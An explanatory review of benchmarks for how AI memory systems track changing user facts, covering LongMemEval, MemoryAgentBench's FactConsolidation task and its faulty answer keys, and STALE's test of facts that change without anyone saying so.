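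The full results of the hand-typed trial of August 2024 include Coze and show each assistant with two different models.

| System | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT with memory | GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT with memory | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| Coze with memory | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze with memory | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% |

It is odd that ChatGPT did better with the smaller model, but on 97 questions chance alone could produce a gap of 13 points.

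Coze mainly failed to record facts, while ChatGPT mainly overwrote them. ChatGPT usually recorded a fact correctly straight after the session but altered it later, when it compressed what it had stored. For example, it might shorten "moved from Seattle to Portland in early June" to "recently moved", which loses both cities.

The two faults affect a changed fact differently. If a system doesn't record the June session, it keeps the March address and the assistant confidently gives the wrong city. A system that overwrites should replace the old address with the new one as the current value, but leave other facts unchanged. These faults were found in an earlier version of ChatGPT, but its redesigned memory still rewrites a summary, so the same kind of loss remains possible.

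### A cleaned release and a second version

If a user in a filler chat says "I live in Denver", the history contains a third home city and the answer key may no longer be right. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid such conflicts but didn't catch them all. In September 2025, they removed sessions that interfered with the answers and released a cleaned version, which their instructions now point to. Context Rot, a study of long inputs, used a separate file, Hugging Face's *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval*, so "cleaned" doesn't always refer to the same data. Scores from before and after the cleaning aren't strictly comparable, and some researchers don't report which files they used.

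The second version of the benchmark, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026), tests whether an AI agent that has worked on a website many times has learned its layout, workflows and quirks. Its 451 questions come with histories of 25 million or 115 million tokens. Some questions concern change, but in how a web page responds to an action. The 2024 questions are still the relevant ones for changing facts about a user.

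### Scores in 2026

The best systems now answer nearly all the knowledge-update questions correctly. The most detailed recent figures come from Chanhnourack, who ran several reader models on the cleaned S version. Archivist gives the reader up to 16 sessions, plus an index of relevant statements compiled by ordinary code. For comparison, he also gave one reader only the sessions that a plain similarity search found, up to ten of them. GPT-4o judged the answers, using the stricter knowledge-update prompt. Where the table below shows two numbers, he ran the test twice.

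| Question type | Questions | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol, plain search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge update | 72 | 69, 70 | 70, 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Said by the user | 64 | 64, 64 | 63, 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Said by the assistant | 56 | 56, 56 | 56, 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Preference | 30 | 30, 28 | 29, 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Multi-session | 121 | 110, 109 | 110, 106 | 106 | 98 |
| Temporal | 127 | 123, 123 | 122, 122 | 122 | 111 |
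| Abstention | 30 | 27, 25 | 26, 27 | 26 | 26 |
| **Total** | **500** | **479, 475** | **476, 474** | **474** | **454** |

The plain search scored the same as the full product on knowledge-update questions. Archivist's advantage comes almost entirely from the multi-session and temporal questions. With a reader this strong, the knowledge-update questions can no longer show which memory system is better. A score of 70 out of 72 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 99%, so the difference between 69 and 71 is not evidence that one system is better.

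The highest published knowledge-update score appears to be 78 out of 78, including the six questions without an answer. Chronos, a system that the consulting firm PwC described in March 2026, achieved it with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reader. Chanhnourack, who quotes this result, reports 75 out of 78 for Archivist, counted the same way. In total, Chronos got 478 questions right, while Archivist got 479 in one run and 475 in another. When Chanhnourack had the judge mark the same answers from Archivist's better run again, three verdicts changed and the total fell from 479 to 478.

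Both results come from companies with a product to promote. Chanhnourack used all 500 questions while developing Archivist and admits that he didn't test it on any unseen questions, so Archivist would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Weaker models leave more room for improvement. On the same Archivist inputs, Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, scored 93 out of 500. In *Memory as Code* (2026), which used a Qwen model, a new memory system beat the strongest of four others by 10.26 points on knowledge updates, so the strongest of the four must have scored below 90%. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports 75.2% overall, using the original judge and all its original prompts. On the questions used for comparison, adding a layer to manage how memories age raised the overall score by 2.2 points but lowered the knowledge-update score by 6.4, although one would expect such a layer to help with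 changed facts. An earlier draft had claimed a 6.4-point gain on knowledge updates, but the claim was withdrawn because no data could be found to support it.

As on LoCoMo, published scores are hard to compare because they use different readers and judges. Some of the best-known scores were also calculated differently or came from a different test file. Chanhnourack found that Mastra, another memory product, had averaged its scores across categories to get 94.87%, while its raw count was 468 out of 500, or 93.6%. A claim of 481 came from the oracle file, which has almost nothing to search through.

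MemPalace's much-quoted 96.6% measures only retrieval. As *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) explains, it is the share of questions where the top five results included at least one session containing the answer. This is a poor measure for changed facts in particular, because the benchmark counts both the old and the new session as evidence. A search that found only Ruth's Seattle session would seem to count as a success.

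### Does a high score involve memory at all?

Like a LoCoMo conversation, an S history can fit in a single prompt. Wu and colleagues designed it to fit a context window of 128,000 tokens, and some current models accept about a million. A company could paste the whole history into the prompt and report a LongMemEval score without using a memory store. *Memanto* (2026), a paper on another memory system, raises the related concern that as context windows grow, the scores increasingly reflect how well the model reasons rather than how well the memory works.

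In one recent comparison, no memory system tested was more accurate than giving the model the full history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.6% with the full history in its input. The best memory system, the paper's own, scored 65.6% with the same model, and Mem0 scored 59.4%.

*Hindsight is 20/20* found the opposite with a smaller model. An open model with 20 billion parameters scored 39.0% when it read the full history and 83.6% when it used Hindsight's store. Vectorize helped write the paper and has an interest in the result, but a 45-point gap is hard to attribute to choices in the set-up. So a model may be able to read a full history but not use it well, and a store can then help a great deal.

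I think the objection is right that an S score alone is not evidence about memory. It can be evidence only if the testers say what text they gave the reader, and preferably they should also report the same reader's score with the full history. Chanhnourack's results ranged from 93 to 479 on the same retrieved text, which suggests that the choice of reader can matter more than anything the memory system does.

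One reply is to use M, which at 1.5 million tokens exceeds even a one-million-token window. It is too long for long-context testing, according to the benchmark's own instructions, so most systems have to store the history and search it. Wu and colleagues ran retrieval experiments on M, but few others seem to have used it. Nobody appears to have counted systematically how often papers report results on M. Of the 2026 papers discussed here that name the version, Chanhnourack, *MoM* and *Fortunate Recall* used S, and only *Memory Type Varies* (2026) used M as well. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, also runs S by default, and users have to request M explicitly. AgentScope's *LongMemEval Benchmark*, the instructions for testing a memory system called ReMe, uses only the cleaned S file.

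Cost is probably the main reason. *Memory Type Varies* counts 25,097 sessions in all of S and 249,525 in all of M. A system that calls a language model to extract facts from each session would need about 250,000 calls before it could answer all the questions in M.

M is also a smaller advance for testing changing facts than its length suggests, because it has the same 500 questions as S with more unrelated chats around them. Ruth's move to Portland would be harder to find among 500 sessions than among 50, but the assistant would still have only one change to track.

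### What a high score establishes

A typical knowledge-update item has one old value and one new one. To see what a high score means, let *n* be the probability that the reader receives the new value, *b* the share of those cases in which it also receives the old one, and *c* the probability that it then chooses the new one. If the reader always answers correctly when it sees only the new value, and never without it, the score is

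*s* = *n*[(1 − *b*) + *bc*].

Suppose a retriever always finds Ruth's June session and never the one from March. Then *b* = 0 and *s* = *n*, so the score measures recall, and a system with *n* = 97% scores 97% even if its reader would choose between the two cities at random. If the reader always sees both sessions, *b* = 1 and *s* = *nc*, so the reader needs a *c* of at least 97% to get the same score.

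Archivist's results are close to the second case. For 462 of the 470 answerable questions, the reader's input contained every evidence session, including the outdated one. A score of 69 to 71 out of 72 is therefore good evidence that the best current readers pick the newer of two dated statements when they see both and the question asks about that fact directly. GPT-6.1 Sol also did so without Archivist's index. This is progress since 2024, when GPT-4o often had trouble even finding the relevant text in a history of the same length.

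But a simple rule would also do well, and *MoM* applies one in code. When two retrieved messages are similar but have different dates, a language model checks whether they give different values for the same fact. If they do, the program deletes the earlier message, so the model never has to determine which value is current. This works for a single change that the user reports in order. It could fail if Ruth mentioned in September that she had been living in Seattle when she adopted her cat, because the newest message about her home would then name the old city.

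A system could also do very well on most of these items by erasing every old value, but it then couldn't answer a question about where she lived in April. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% on LongMemEval with a Qwen model small enough to run locally, but cautions that the score doesn't prove the system has eliminated errors from outdated facts. It adds that keeping a date or a quotation with each record doesn't establish which record is current.

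Like LoCoMo's questions, the knowledge-update questions tend to name the fact they are about, so a system could answer all 72 correctly without having to infer that Ruth's request for a dentist depends on where she lives.

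## Choosing the newest version when old and new are both in view

On LongMemEval, a strong reader given both of Ruth's cities nearly always picks the newer one, but it has only one change to track. MemoryAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark, has a harder test that puts thousands of facts in a single list, replaces many of them further down, and includes some questions that depend on several facts at once. Most systems have done very badly on it, though an audit from October 2026 shows that the scores are somewhat misleading.

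### The rule and the task

To apply the rule that the newest statement wins, a system first has to group the statements that are about the same thing. Call a subject and an attribute, such as Ruth and her home city, a slot. If *C* is the set of statements about one slot and *n*(*s*) is the position of statement *s* in time, the current value is the one given in

*s*\* = arg max *n*(*s*), taken over all *s* in *C*,

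which is simply the statement with the highest position. The rule doesn't check whether that statement is true. *MemTxn* (2026), a paper on a memory system that uses it, limits it to settings where order in time defines the current version, so it is no help when neither of two conflicting statements replaces the other.

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, turned the rule into a test called FactConsolidation. It is part of MemoryAgentBench, which also tests finding facts, learning a task from examples and understanding long texts. The researchers took pairs of sentences, one stating a true fact and the other a made-up fact that contradicts it, from MQuAKE, an older dataset for testing edits to the facts stored in a model. They numbered every sentence, always giving the true fact a lower number than the made-up one, and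 joined the sentences into lists of about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens (6K to 262K below).

A list has no users, sessions or dates, so it is not much like a chat history. Systems receive it in chunks, each with a request to memorize the facts, and get the questions at the end. The prompt states that newer facts have larger numbers, and it instructs the system to resolve conflicts by finding the newest fact and to ignore what is true in the real world. Answers are graded without an LLM judge and count as correct if they contain the text of the answer key.

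A single-hop question concerns one slot, such as the country where a certain tool was created. A multi-hop question requires several linked slots, such as the place where person B's spouse died. The system has to find B's current spouse and then look up where that person died, using the newest statement both times. If it uses an outdated statement about B's spouse, it will look up the wrong person's place of death, even if it chooses the newest statement at the second step.

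### Scores by length and number of hops

The table gives Hu and colleagues' results as percentages, single-hop first and multi-hop second. The first five rows are models that had the list in their input. The rest are search or memory systems that used GPT-4o mini as the reader. BM25 is a standard keyword search, and HippoRAG-v2 is a research system that searches a graph of facts.

| System | 6K | 32K | 64K | 262K |
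|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 / 28 | 88 / 10 | 85 / 13 | 60 / 5 |
| o4-mini | 100 / 80 | 61 / 14 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | – | 82 / 7 | 72 / 9 | 36 / 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 46 / 2 | 45 / 2 | 43 / 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | – | – | 78 / 28 |
| BM25 | – | – | – | 48 / 3 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | – | – | – | 54 / 5 |
| Mem0 | – | 22 / 3 | 8 / 2 | 18 / 2 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 7 / 3 |

Compounding errors alone don't explain the low multi-hop scores. If a model gets each link right independently with probability *p*, it gets a chain of *h* links right with probability *p*^*h*. Based on GPT-4o's 92% on the shortest list, we would expect about 85% for two links and 72% for four, but it scored 28%. The answer format probably accounts for much of the gap. Hu and colleagues asked for only the answer, in at most ten tokens, so GPT-4o couldn't write down the spouse's name before looking up the place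 of death. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, got 80% on the same questions. Its score fell to 14% on the 32K list, so reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

Some of the drop at 262K comes from missing text rather than from choosing the wrong version. GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000 tokens, and the test set-up discards the earliest text when a list is too long, so GPT-4o received only about the last half. The whole list fit in GPT-4.1 mini's context window, but that model still scored 24 points lower on single-hop questions. The very low scores for Mem0 and Zep also call for some caution. To save money, Hu and colleagues fed these systems chunks of 4,096 tokens, or hundreds of short sentences at a time, while BM25 and HippoRAG-v2 got chunks of 512. Mem0 was also built for a different task, picking out facts about a user from conversation.

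A firmer instruction did not clearly help. With a prompt telling it always to overwrite the earlier fact, GPT-4.1 mini went from 36% to 40% on single-hop questions and from 5% to 4% on multi-hop. Neither change means much with 100 questions of each kind, and the original prompt already contained the rule. A second prompt told the model to discard an earlier fact only if a later one explicitly denied it, and the single-hop score fell to 28%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the instruction being more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the instruction, kept the old fact and was marked wrong, because the replacement sentences in FactConsolidation don't deny anything.

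### A program that only applies the rule

The rule is simple enough for ordinary code to apply. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), both at Salesforce, wrote a program to see how much of the test this would solve. The program contains no language model and involves no training.

The program compares each numbered sentence with 35 fixed patterns, such as "The capital of X is Y", and stores the subject, the relation and the value. When two sentences have the same subject and relation, it keeps the value from the one with the higher number. For each question, it finds a name that also appears in the stored facts and follows up to six links from there, using a fixed table of keywords to identify which links the question is about. If it finds no plausible path, it abstains, which counts as wrong. The authors developed the program on the 6K list, froze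 it, and then ran it on the other three lists.

The program answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly, or 80.25%. On the three lists that the authors hadn't used during development, it scored 74.5%. At 262K it got 88% of single-hop and 36% of multi-hop questions right, ahead of GPT-5 mini, the best published system at that length, on both. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the authors wrote the program's patterns to match the sentences in this dataset, but it shows that most of the questions require only careful bookkeeping.

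The questions do test replacement, though. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp made the program keep the first statement about each slot instead of the last, it lost 526 of its 642 correct answers. Nearly all of the 116 questions it still got right were single-hop and asked about a fact that never changes in the list, so any system that finds the fact answers them correctly.

### New Delhi and Grosseto

The program missed 158 questions. In 78 of them, the newest facts could lead to the right answer, but the program took a wrong path or stopped too early. In another 13, it needed a sentence that its patterns didn't cover. In the other 67, following the rule itself leads to a different answer from the one in the answer key.

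One of these questions, from the 6K list, asks for the capital of the country where the sport played by Rogério Ceni, a Brazilian footballer, originated. In the list's made-up world, that country is India. Statement 158 reads "The capital of India is New Delhi." and statement 341 reads "The capital of India is Grosseto." The later statement takes precedence, so the answer should be Grosseto, a town in Tuscany, but the answer key has New Delhi. A system therefore gets the question wrong if it follows the instructions, and right if it ignores the list at the last step and uses real geography.

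This probably happened because MQuAKE's edits belong to separate questions. The edit that moved the sport to India was written for a question in which India's capital is still New Delhi. Another question's edit moved the capital to Grosseto, and putting both edits into one list changed the correct answer to the first question but not its answer key. The same pair of sentences spoils a second question, about the founder of the company that makes the Ford F-Series. According to MQuAKE's instructions, applying many of its edits together can cause conflicts.

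Of the 67 questions, 60 are multi-hop, which makes sense because a longer chain gives other questions' edits more chances to interfere. At 262K, 34 of the 100 multi-hop questions are among these 60, so a system that applied the rule perfectly would score only about 66% on those 100.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that their program cannot reach the answer keys, but they do not claim that all the keys are wrong. A fuller set of patterns might let the program reach one or two of them. Two language models separately read the original sentences for all 67 questions and agreed that each key depended on a replaced fact.

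The authors then gave all 800 questions to two Gemini models with the whole list in their input, and to their own approximate version of the BM25 system. The table shows the percentage each got right.

| Questions | Number | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | BM25 with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program answers correctly | 642 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 41.6 |
| The key is reachable, but the program misses it | 78 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 12.8 |
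| The rule can't reach the key | 67 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 6.0 |
| The program can't read a sentence it needs | 13 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 30.8 |
| **All** | **800** | **75.0** | **74.1** | **35.6** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the answer key on seven of the 67 questions (10.4%). Without those questions, its overall score would rise from 75.0% to about 81%. The faulty keys don't explain all its errors, though, because it also missed 98 questions that the program got right, 61 of them on the longest list. On the multi-hop questions at 262K, it got only 4 of the 36 that the program solved, compared with 1 of the 34 with unreachable keys. It mostly fails at that length whether or not the key is sound, so Hu and colleagues' main finding, that these models fail on long lists and chained questions, still holds.

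### Is this forgetting?

Hu and colleagues call the ability that FactConsolidation tests "selective forgetting." They argue that any memory has limited space and must discard outdated material, and that, unlike earlier tests of updating, their task emphasizes actively removing it. Others have adopted the name. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), for example, uses it as one of four categories for comparing agent software.

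The score doesn't measure whether a system removes old facts, however. A model with the entire list in its input has removed nothing, and it can still get full marks by picking the highest number. As on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, a system can do well whether it erases every old value or keeps them all. A low score could mean that a system keeps using old facts, but it could also mean that it didn't find the new one, made a mistake partway through a chain, or followed the rule to Grosseto.

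The data files still have the label "Conflict Resolution", which is more accurate but still overstates the task, since the prompt tells the system how to resolve every conflict. The task measures whether a system can keep track of the latest values of many slots and combine them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test products such as Mem0 or Zep, so their results don't show which of these explanations applies to the lowest scores in the first table.

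### Swapping one sentence

For 496 of the 800 questions in the BM25 runs, the retrieved text contained every statement the program had used, but GPT-4o mini answered only 262 of those questions correctly. Finding the new fact is therefore not enough to ensure a correct answer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how an outdated fact affects a model that has also been given the new one.

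They used the 74 single-hop questions on the 6K list that have an older, conflicting statement. For each question, they prepared two sets of four statements. The first set had the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one. The prompt was identical and told the model that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

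| Reader | Newest and three unrelated | Newest, outdated and two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value. For example, the list first credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais and later to Thomas Kyd. Both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when they saw only the later statement, but could switch to Beaumarchais when they saw both statements.

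The input was only four sentences long and always contained the new fact, so neither retrieval nor length can explain the errors. The experiment measures *c*, defined above for LongMemEval as the probability that a reader picks the new value when it sees both. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than chance, with *c* below one half.

In FactConsolidation, the outdated value often matches what the model learned in training and the new one contradicts it. Beaumarchais, for example, really did write the play. The test therefore mixes up two tendencies, sticking with an old statement and sticking with the truth. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating them by reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. A model has no prior belief about where Ruth lives, so the effect could well be weaker for personal facts. The two models are also small, come from the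 same family and are older than the best readers on LongMemEval. The authors had also used the same 74 questions while writing their prompt, though both sets of statements benefited from that.

They also varied how much text the reader got by ranking statements with BM25 and adding them in order until they reached a limit. A larger limit meant more sentences around the same key facts. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 6K list were as follows.

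| Limit in tokens | Average number of statements | All 100 questions | 74 questions with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 45% | 25.7% |
| 128 | 9 | 40% | 20.3% |
| 256 | 17 | 36% | 16.2% |
| 512 | 34 | 32% | 12.2% |

The newest statement was present every time, and the outdated one was also present for every conflict question. The extra sentences seem to have made an already difficult choice harder, since they can't have introduced the old value. On the 26 questions without a conflict, accuracy fell only from 100% to 88.5%. The 32K list showed the same pattern, with 69% at the smallest limit and 58% at the largest. Retrieving more records as a precaution, as designers often do, can lower accuracy when the reader is weak and some of the records are out of date.

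The marking is imperfect here as well. The answer "rugby union" was marked correct when the key was "rugby", although "rugby union" was the outdated value. "Goalie" was marked wrong because the key was "goaltender". Some answers contained both the old and new values. These cases were too few to account for a drop of 55 points.

### When a fact changes many times

Each question in that experiment has at most one outdated value, but a person's running times, weight or project deadlines may change every few weeks. Each change adds another old value that competes with the current one. Competing memories make recall harder, an effect psychologists call interference, and Hu and colleagues give it as a reason for including their test. A reader that chose at random between *k* old values and the current one would be right 1/(*k* + 1) of the time, or half the time after one change and a fifth of the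 time after four.

An assistant's search can favour the outdated version of a fact. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, give the example of a runner who tells an assistant that their best time for five kilometres is 27:12, and months later mentions beating their record with 25:50. A question about the record matches the first message better, because that message states the time plainly, so the retriever tends to return it.

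To test repeated changes, Qin and Lu adapted ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, so that facts went through chains of revisions. A system that stored everything and worked out the current value only when needed fell to 25% as the revisions accumulated. Their own system, which works out the current value as each revision arrives, stayed at 100%. They designed both the test and this system, and a perfect score would be hard to match in conversation, where people often mention a change only in passing. Still, the comparison supports working out the current value early, because a system that waits has to find every revision and put them in order each time somebody asks.

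A fact can also change back. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested Mem0 on invented records. It answered 4 of 17 questions correctly when a value had changed and then been restored, compared with 10 of 17 when the value had changed without being restored. These samples are tiny, but there is a plausible way for a system to fail here. If Ruth moves back to Seattle and the store already holds "lives in Seattle", the software may skip her new statement as a duplicate, leaving Portland as the newest record.

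### Letting code choose

If models are unreliable at picking the highest number, a program could do it for them. In *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) have a language model read the retrieved text and list the statements that could answer the question, along with their numbers. A line of Python then picks the statement with the highest number. The system breaks multi-hop questions into steps and repeats this process at each step.

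With GPT-4o mini, the new method got 78.0% on single-hop questions and 30.2% on multi-hop. With GPT-4o, it got 94.8% and 51.5%. At 262K, the GPT-4o mini version beat HippoRAG-v2 by 28 points on single-hop questions. Reddy and Challaram also tested a version in which the model answered directly from the same retrieved text. The new method beat that version by 10.8 points on average and by 21 points on the longest list.

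The gain can't all be credited to the Python, because the two versions also differed in their prompts, output format and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are), as the authors point out. Taking the larger of two numbers is not hard for a language model once they are side by side, so most of the gain probably comes from making the model list the relevant statements before the model or the code chooses between them.

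The method didn't help on ordinary conversations. On 45 knowledge-update questions from LongMemEval, using dates instead of numbers, it scored 57.8%, while letting the model decide scored 64.4%. The difference is only three questions, so it doesn't show that code is worse, but the large gains seen on FactConsolidation didn't appear here.

In conversation, the harder step is deciding which statements are about the same slot. FactConsolidation makes this easy because every sentence about a capital has the same form. Even there, Qin and Lu's software split 239 slots into 346 on the 6K list until they added a step to merge duplicates. *MemTxn* treats two records as being about the same slot if their labels are identical or if the words they share make up at least 60% of all the different words in the two labels. By that rule, "Ruth home city" and "Ruth current city" share two words out of four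 and count as different slots, so Ruth could have two current home cities. "Ruth home city" and "Ruth sister home city" share three out of four and count as the same slot. If Ruth's sister later moves to Denver, the system keeps the newest statement and records Denver as Ruth's home city.

### When the program throws away the wrong record

A mistake like that matters most if the system also deletes the record it marks as outdated. Vinayaka measured the effect with 530 questions about invented people and events, each with about ten records to draw on. When all the labels for current and outdated records were correct, dropping the outdated ones raised accuracy by 17.5 points for GPT-4o mini, 20.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.4 for a larger Claude model.

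Vinayaka then introduced wrong labels on a subset of 204 questions. As the errors increased, the advantage of dropping records shrank and then reversed. When up to half the labels were wrong, dropping records lowered each of the three models' scores by about 18 points. The break-even point was between 67% and 76% correct labels, depending on the model. Vinayaka warns against using these figures as a threshold for real systems, because some errors do more damage than others.

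Wrongly deleting a current record is worse than wrongly keeping an outdated one. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka set the error rate at 40% and allowed only one kind of error at a time. When the filter wrongly kept outdated records, filtering still helped by 10.7 points. When it wrongly removed current ones, filtering hurt by an estimated 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error. A reader that gets both Seattle and Portland may still choose correctly, but it can't recover Portland if the program has deleted it.

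Labelling old records instead of deleting them also carries a risk, because wrong labels mislead the reader. When about 61% of the labels were correct, GPT-4o mini scored 11.8 points lower with labelled records than with unlabelled ones. Vinayaka recommends testing on similar data before letting a system delete anything, and otherwise passing on all the records without labels.

The formula used for LongMemEval shows that whether deleting records helps depends on the reader. Suppose a program deletes one of two records, an old one and a new one, and chooses correctly with probability *r*. The score is then *r*, while a reader that sees both records scores *c*, so deleting helps only if *r* is greater than *c*. For Qwen2.5-7B in the four-sentence test, almost any program would be an improvement. For a reader that picks the newer value 97% of the time, as the best ones roughly do on LongMemEval,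 the program would have to be right more than 97% of the time, including when it decides whether two records are about the same slot. As readers improve, they gain less from having code delete records for them.

Qin and Lu's system avoids part of this problem by giving the reader one current value while keeping the old one, with a link recording which value replaced which. In their example, a client's budget is $30,000, a later message raises it to $50,000, and a week after that the user says the increase was a mistake. A store that overwrites its records has lost the $30,000 figure. A plain archive still has it but doesn't show that it is the value to restore. The link lets the system go back one step. In Qin and Lu's tests, the system recovered from every such error, while a store that overwrote its records recovered from none. The user still has to notice the mistake and report it.

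## Noticing that a fact is outdated when nobody says so

In LongMemEval and FactConsolidation, the new value is always stated in the text. In conversation, people often only imply that something has changed. If Ruth had never mentioned moving, and had only asked in June how to swap her Washington driving licence for an Oregon one, a friend would have realized she had left Seattle. An assistant could explain the licence rules correctly and still recommend a Seattle dentist in September.

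*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants notice that a fact is outdated when nobody says so, using 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. The best language model in the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right, and most memory systems got less than 10%.

### Incompatible, but never denied

Chao and colleagues call this situation an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. Suppose an earlier message *m_o* supports a belief *v* about the user, such as "lives in Seattle", and a new message *m_n* arrives. The new message must be incompatible with the belief, given general knowledge *K* about the world:

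*m_n* ⊨_*K* ¬*v*,

where ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not". In addition, no message after *m_o*, including *m_n* itself, may deny the belief, correct it or mark it as outdated. "I no longer live in Seattle" breaks this condition, and so does "actually, I now live in Portland".

The no-denial condition seems to admit some of LongMemEval's conflicts, which Chao and colleagues class as explicit. In the item about a support group, for example, the user never says that the earlier number of sessions is out of date, so the item seems to meet both conditions. Chao and colleagues' benchmark is in practice stricter than their definition, because the instructions for writing a new message also forbid naming the attribute or mentioning anything from the old message. The two messages therefore share very few words, and a search for similar text will often fail to connect them.

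### Changes that spread

Half of the scenarios are same-attribute changes, in which both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland.

The other half are spreading changes, in which a change to one attribute makes a belief about another attribute wrong. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a leg they broke playing basketball. The new message is about the user's health, while the outdated belief is about their commute, and nobody in the conversation connects the two.

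Relying on the newest statement about each fact fails when a change to one fact makes another outdated. Suppose a user says they cycle to work and later mentions injuring a leg playing basketball. "Cycles to work" is still the newest statement about the commute. To notice that it may be outdated, a system has to know that cycling takes two working legs and connect the injury to the commute, which the user didn't mention again.

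### Scorpions and plaster casts

The definition requires entailment, but many everyday clues only make a change more likely. In the paper's example of a spreading change, a user who has settled into Portland's rhythm later mentions that a bark scorpion came inside to escape the dry heat and turned up in one of their boots. Bark scorpions live in the deserts of the American Southwest, so the user may well have moved, but they could also be on holiday or looking after a parent's house in Phoenix. If a Portland resident is twice as likely to be visiting the desert as to have moved there, and equally likely to mention the scorpion in either case, the chance that they have moved is only one in three. An assistant should then treat Portland as uncertain without replacing it, and if the user asks for a dentist, it should ask which city they want one in.

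The example is also an odd fit for its category. Chao and colleagues describe it as a change in climate and pests that spreads to the user's location, but Portland's climate hasn't changed. If the user has moved, the scorpion is a result of the move, so the message is an indirect clue about the same attribute, location. A system has to reason from the clue back to its most likely explanation. This is less certain than reasoning from a broken leg to what it prevents, because a clue usually has several possible explanations. The scores for spreading changes probably mix both kinds of reasoning, since the prompt for writing these changes asks the model to act as a mystery novelist who plants innocent-looking clues.

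A broken leg raises a different problem because the change is temporary. The user can't cycle for a couple of months, but after that the old fact may be right again. Chao and colleagues handled this through the date of the question. A language model estimated the latest date at which the new situation would still affect the answer, such as the end of six weeks in a cast, and a further check moved the question if it came too late. This keeps the expected answers correct, but no scenario asks about the commute a year later, so a system that had permanently dropped the cycling would not lose points.

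### Three questions about each change

Language models wrote most of the material. One model started from a list of 104 attributes, such as pets, allergies and commuting, and invented a person and an old message. Another wrote the conflicting message and checked that each message was plausible on its own and that the conflict was real but unstated. Each message then went into its own simulated chat, among 48 unrelated chats from LongMemEval, which made a history of about 152,000 tokens. At least one researcher reviewed every scenario, and the researchers threw out loosely connected pairs.

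They then put three separate questions to each system about each scenario. The examples here follow the paper's cycling case.

| Question | Example | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question ("state resolution") | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognizing that the old fact may no longer hold |
| Loaded request ("premise resistance") | Since the user cycles every day, plan their bike maintenance | Spotting the false assumption or acknowledging the new situation |
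| Open request ("implicit policy adaptation") | Suggest a commute plan for this week | A plan that fits the new situation and isn't vague |

The old fact is out of date in all 400 STALE scenarios. A system that answered every direct question with "that may have changed" would get full marks on those questions, and the same habit would help with the loaded requests. STALE therefore measures how often a system notices a change, but not how often it wrongly treats a current fact as outdated.

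### The scores

The table gives the percentage of passes for direct questions, loaded requests and open requests, in that order. Claude Opus 4.6 is not in the paper, but the researchers added it on their code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. The last row is the researchers' own memory system. All the memory systems used GPT-4o mini as the reader.

| System | Same attribute | Spreading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
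| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 10 / 42.5 | 21 / 9 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 1.5 / 42 | 25 / 1.5 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 / 1 / 21.5 | 21.5 / 0 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 1.5 / 21.5 | 9 / 0 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
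| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 1.5 / 8 | 5.5 / 5 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 0 / 3 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 1 / 22 | 3.5 / 0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 0.5 / 22.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
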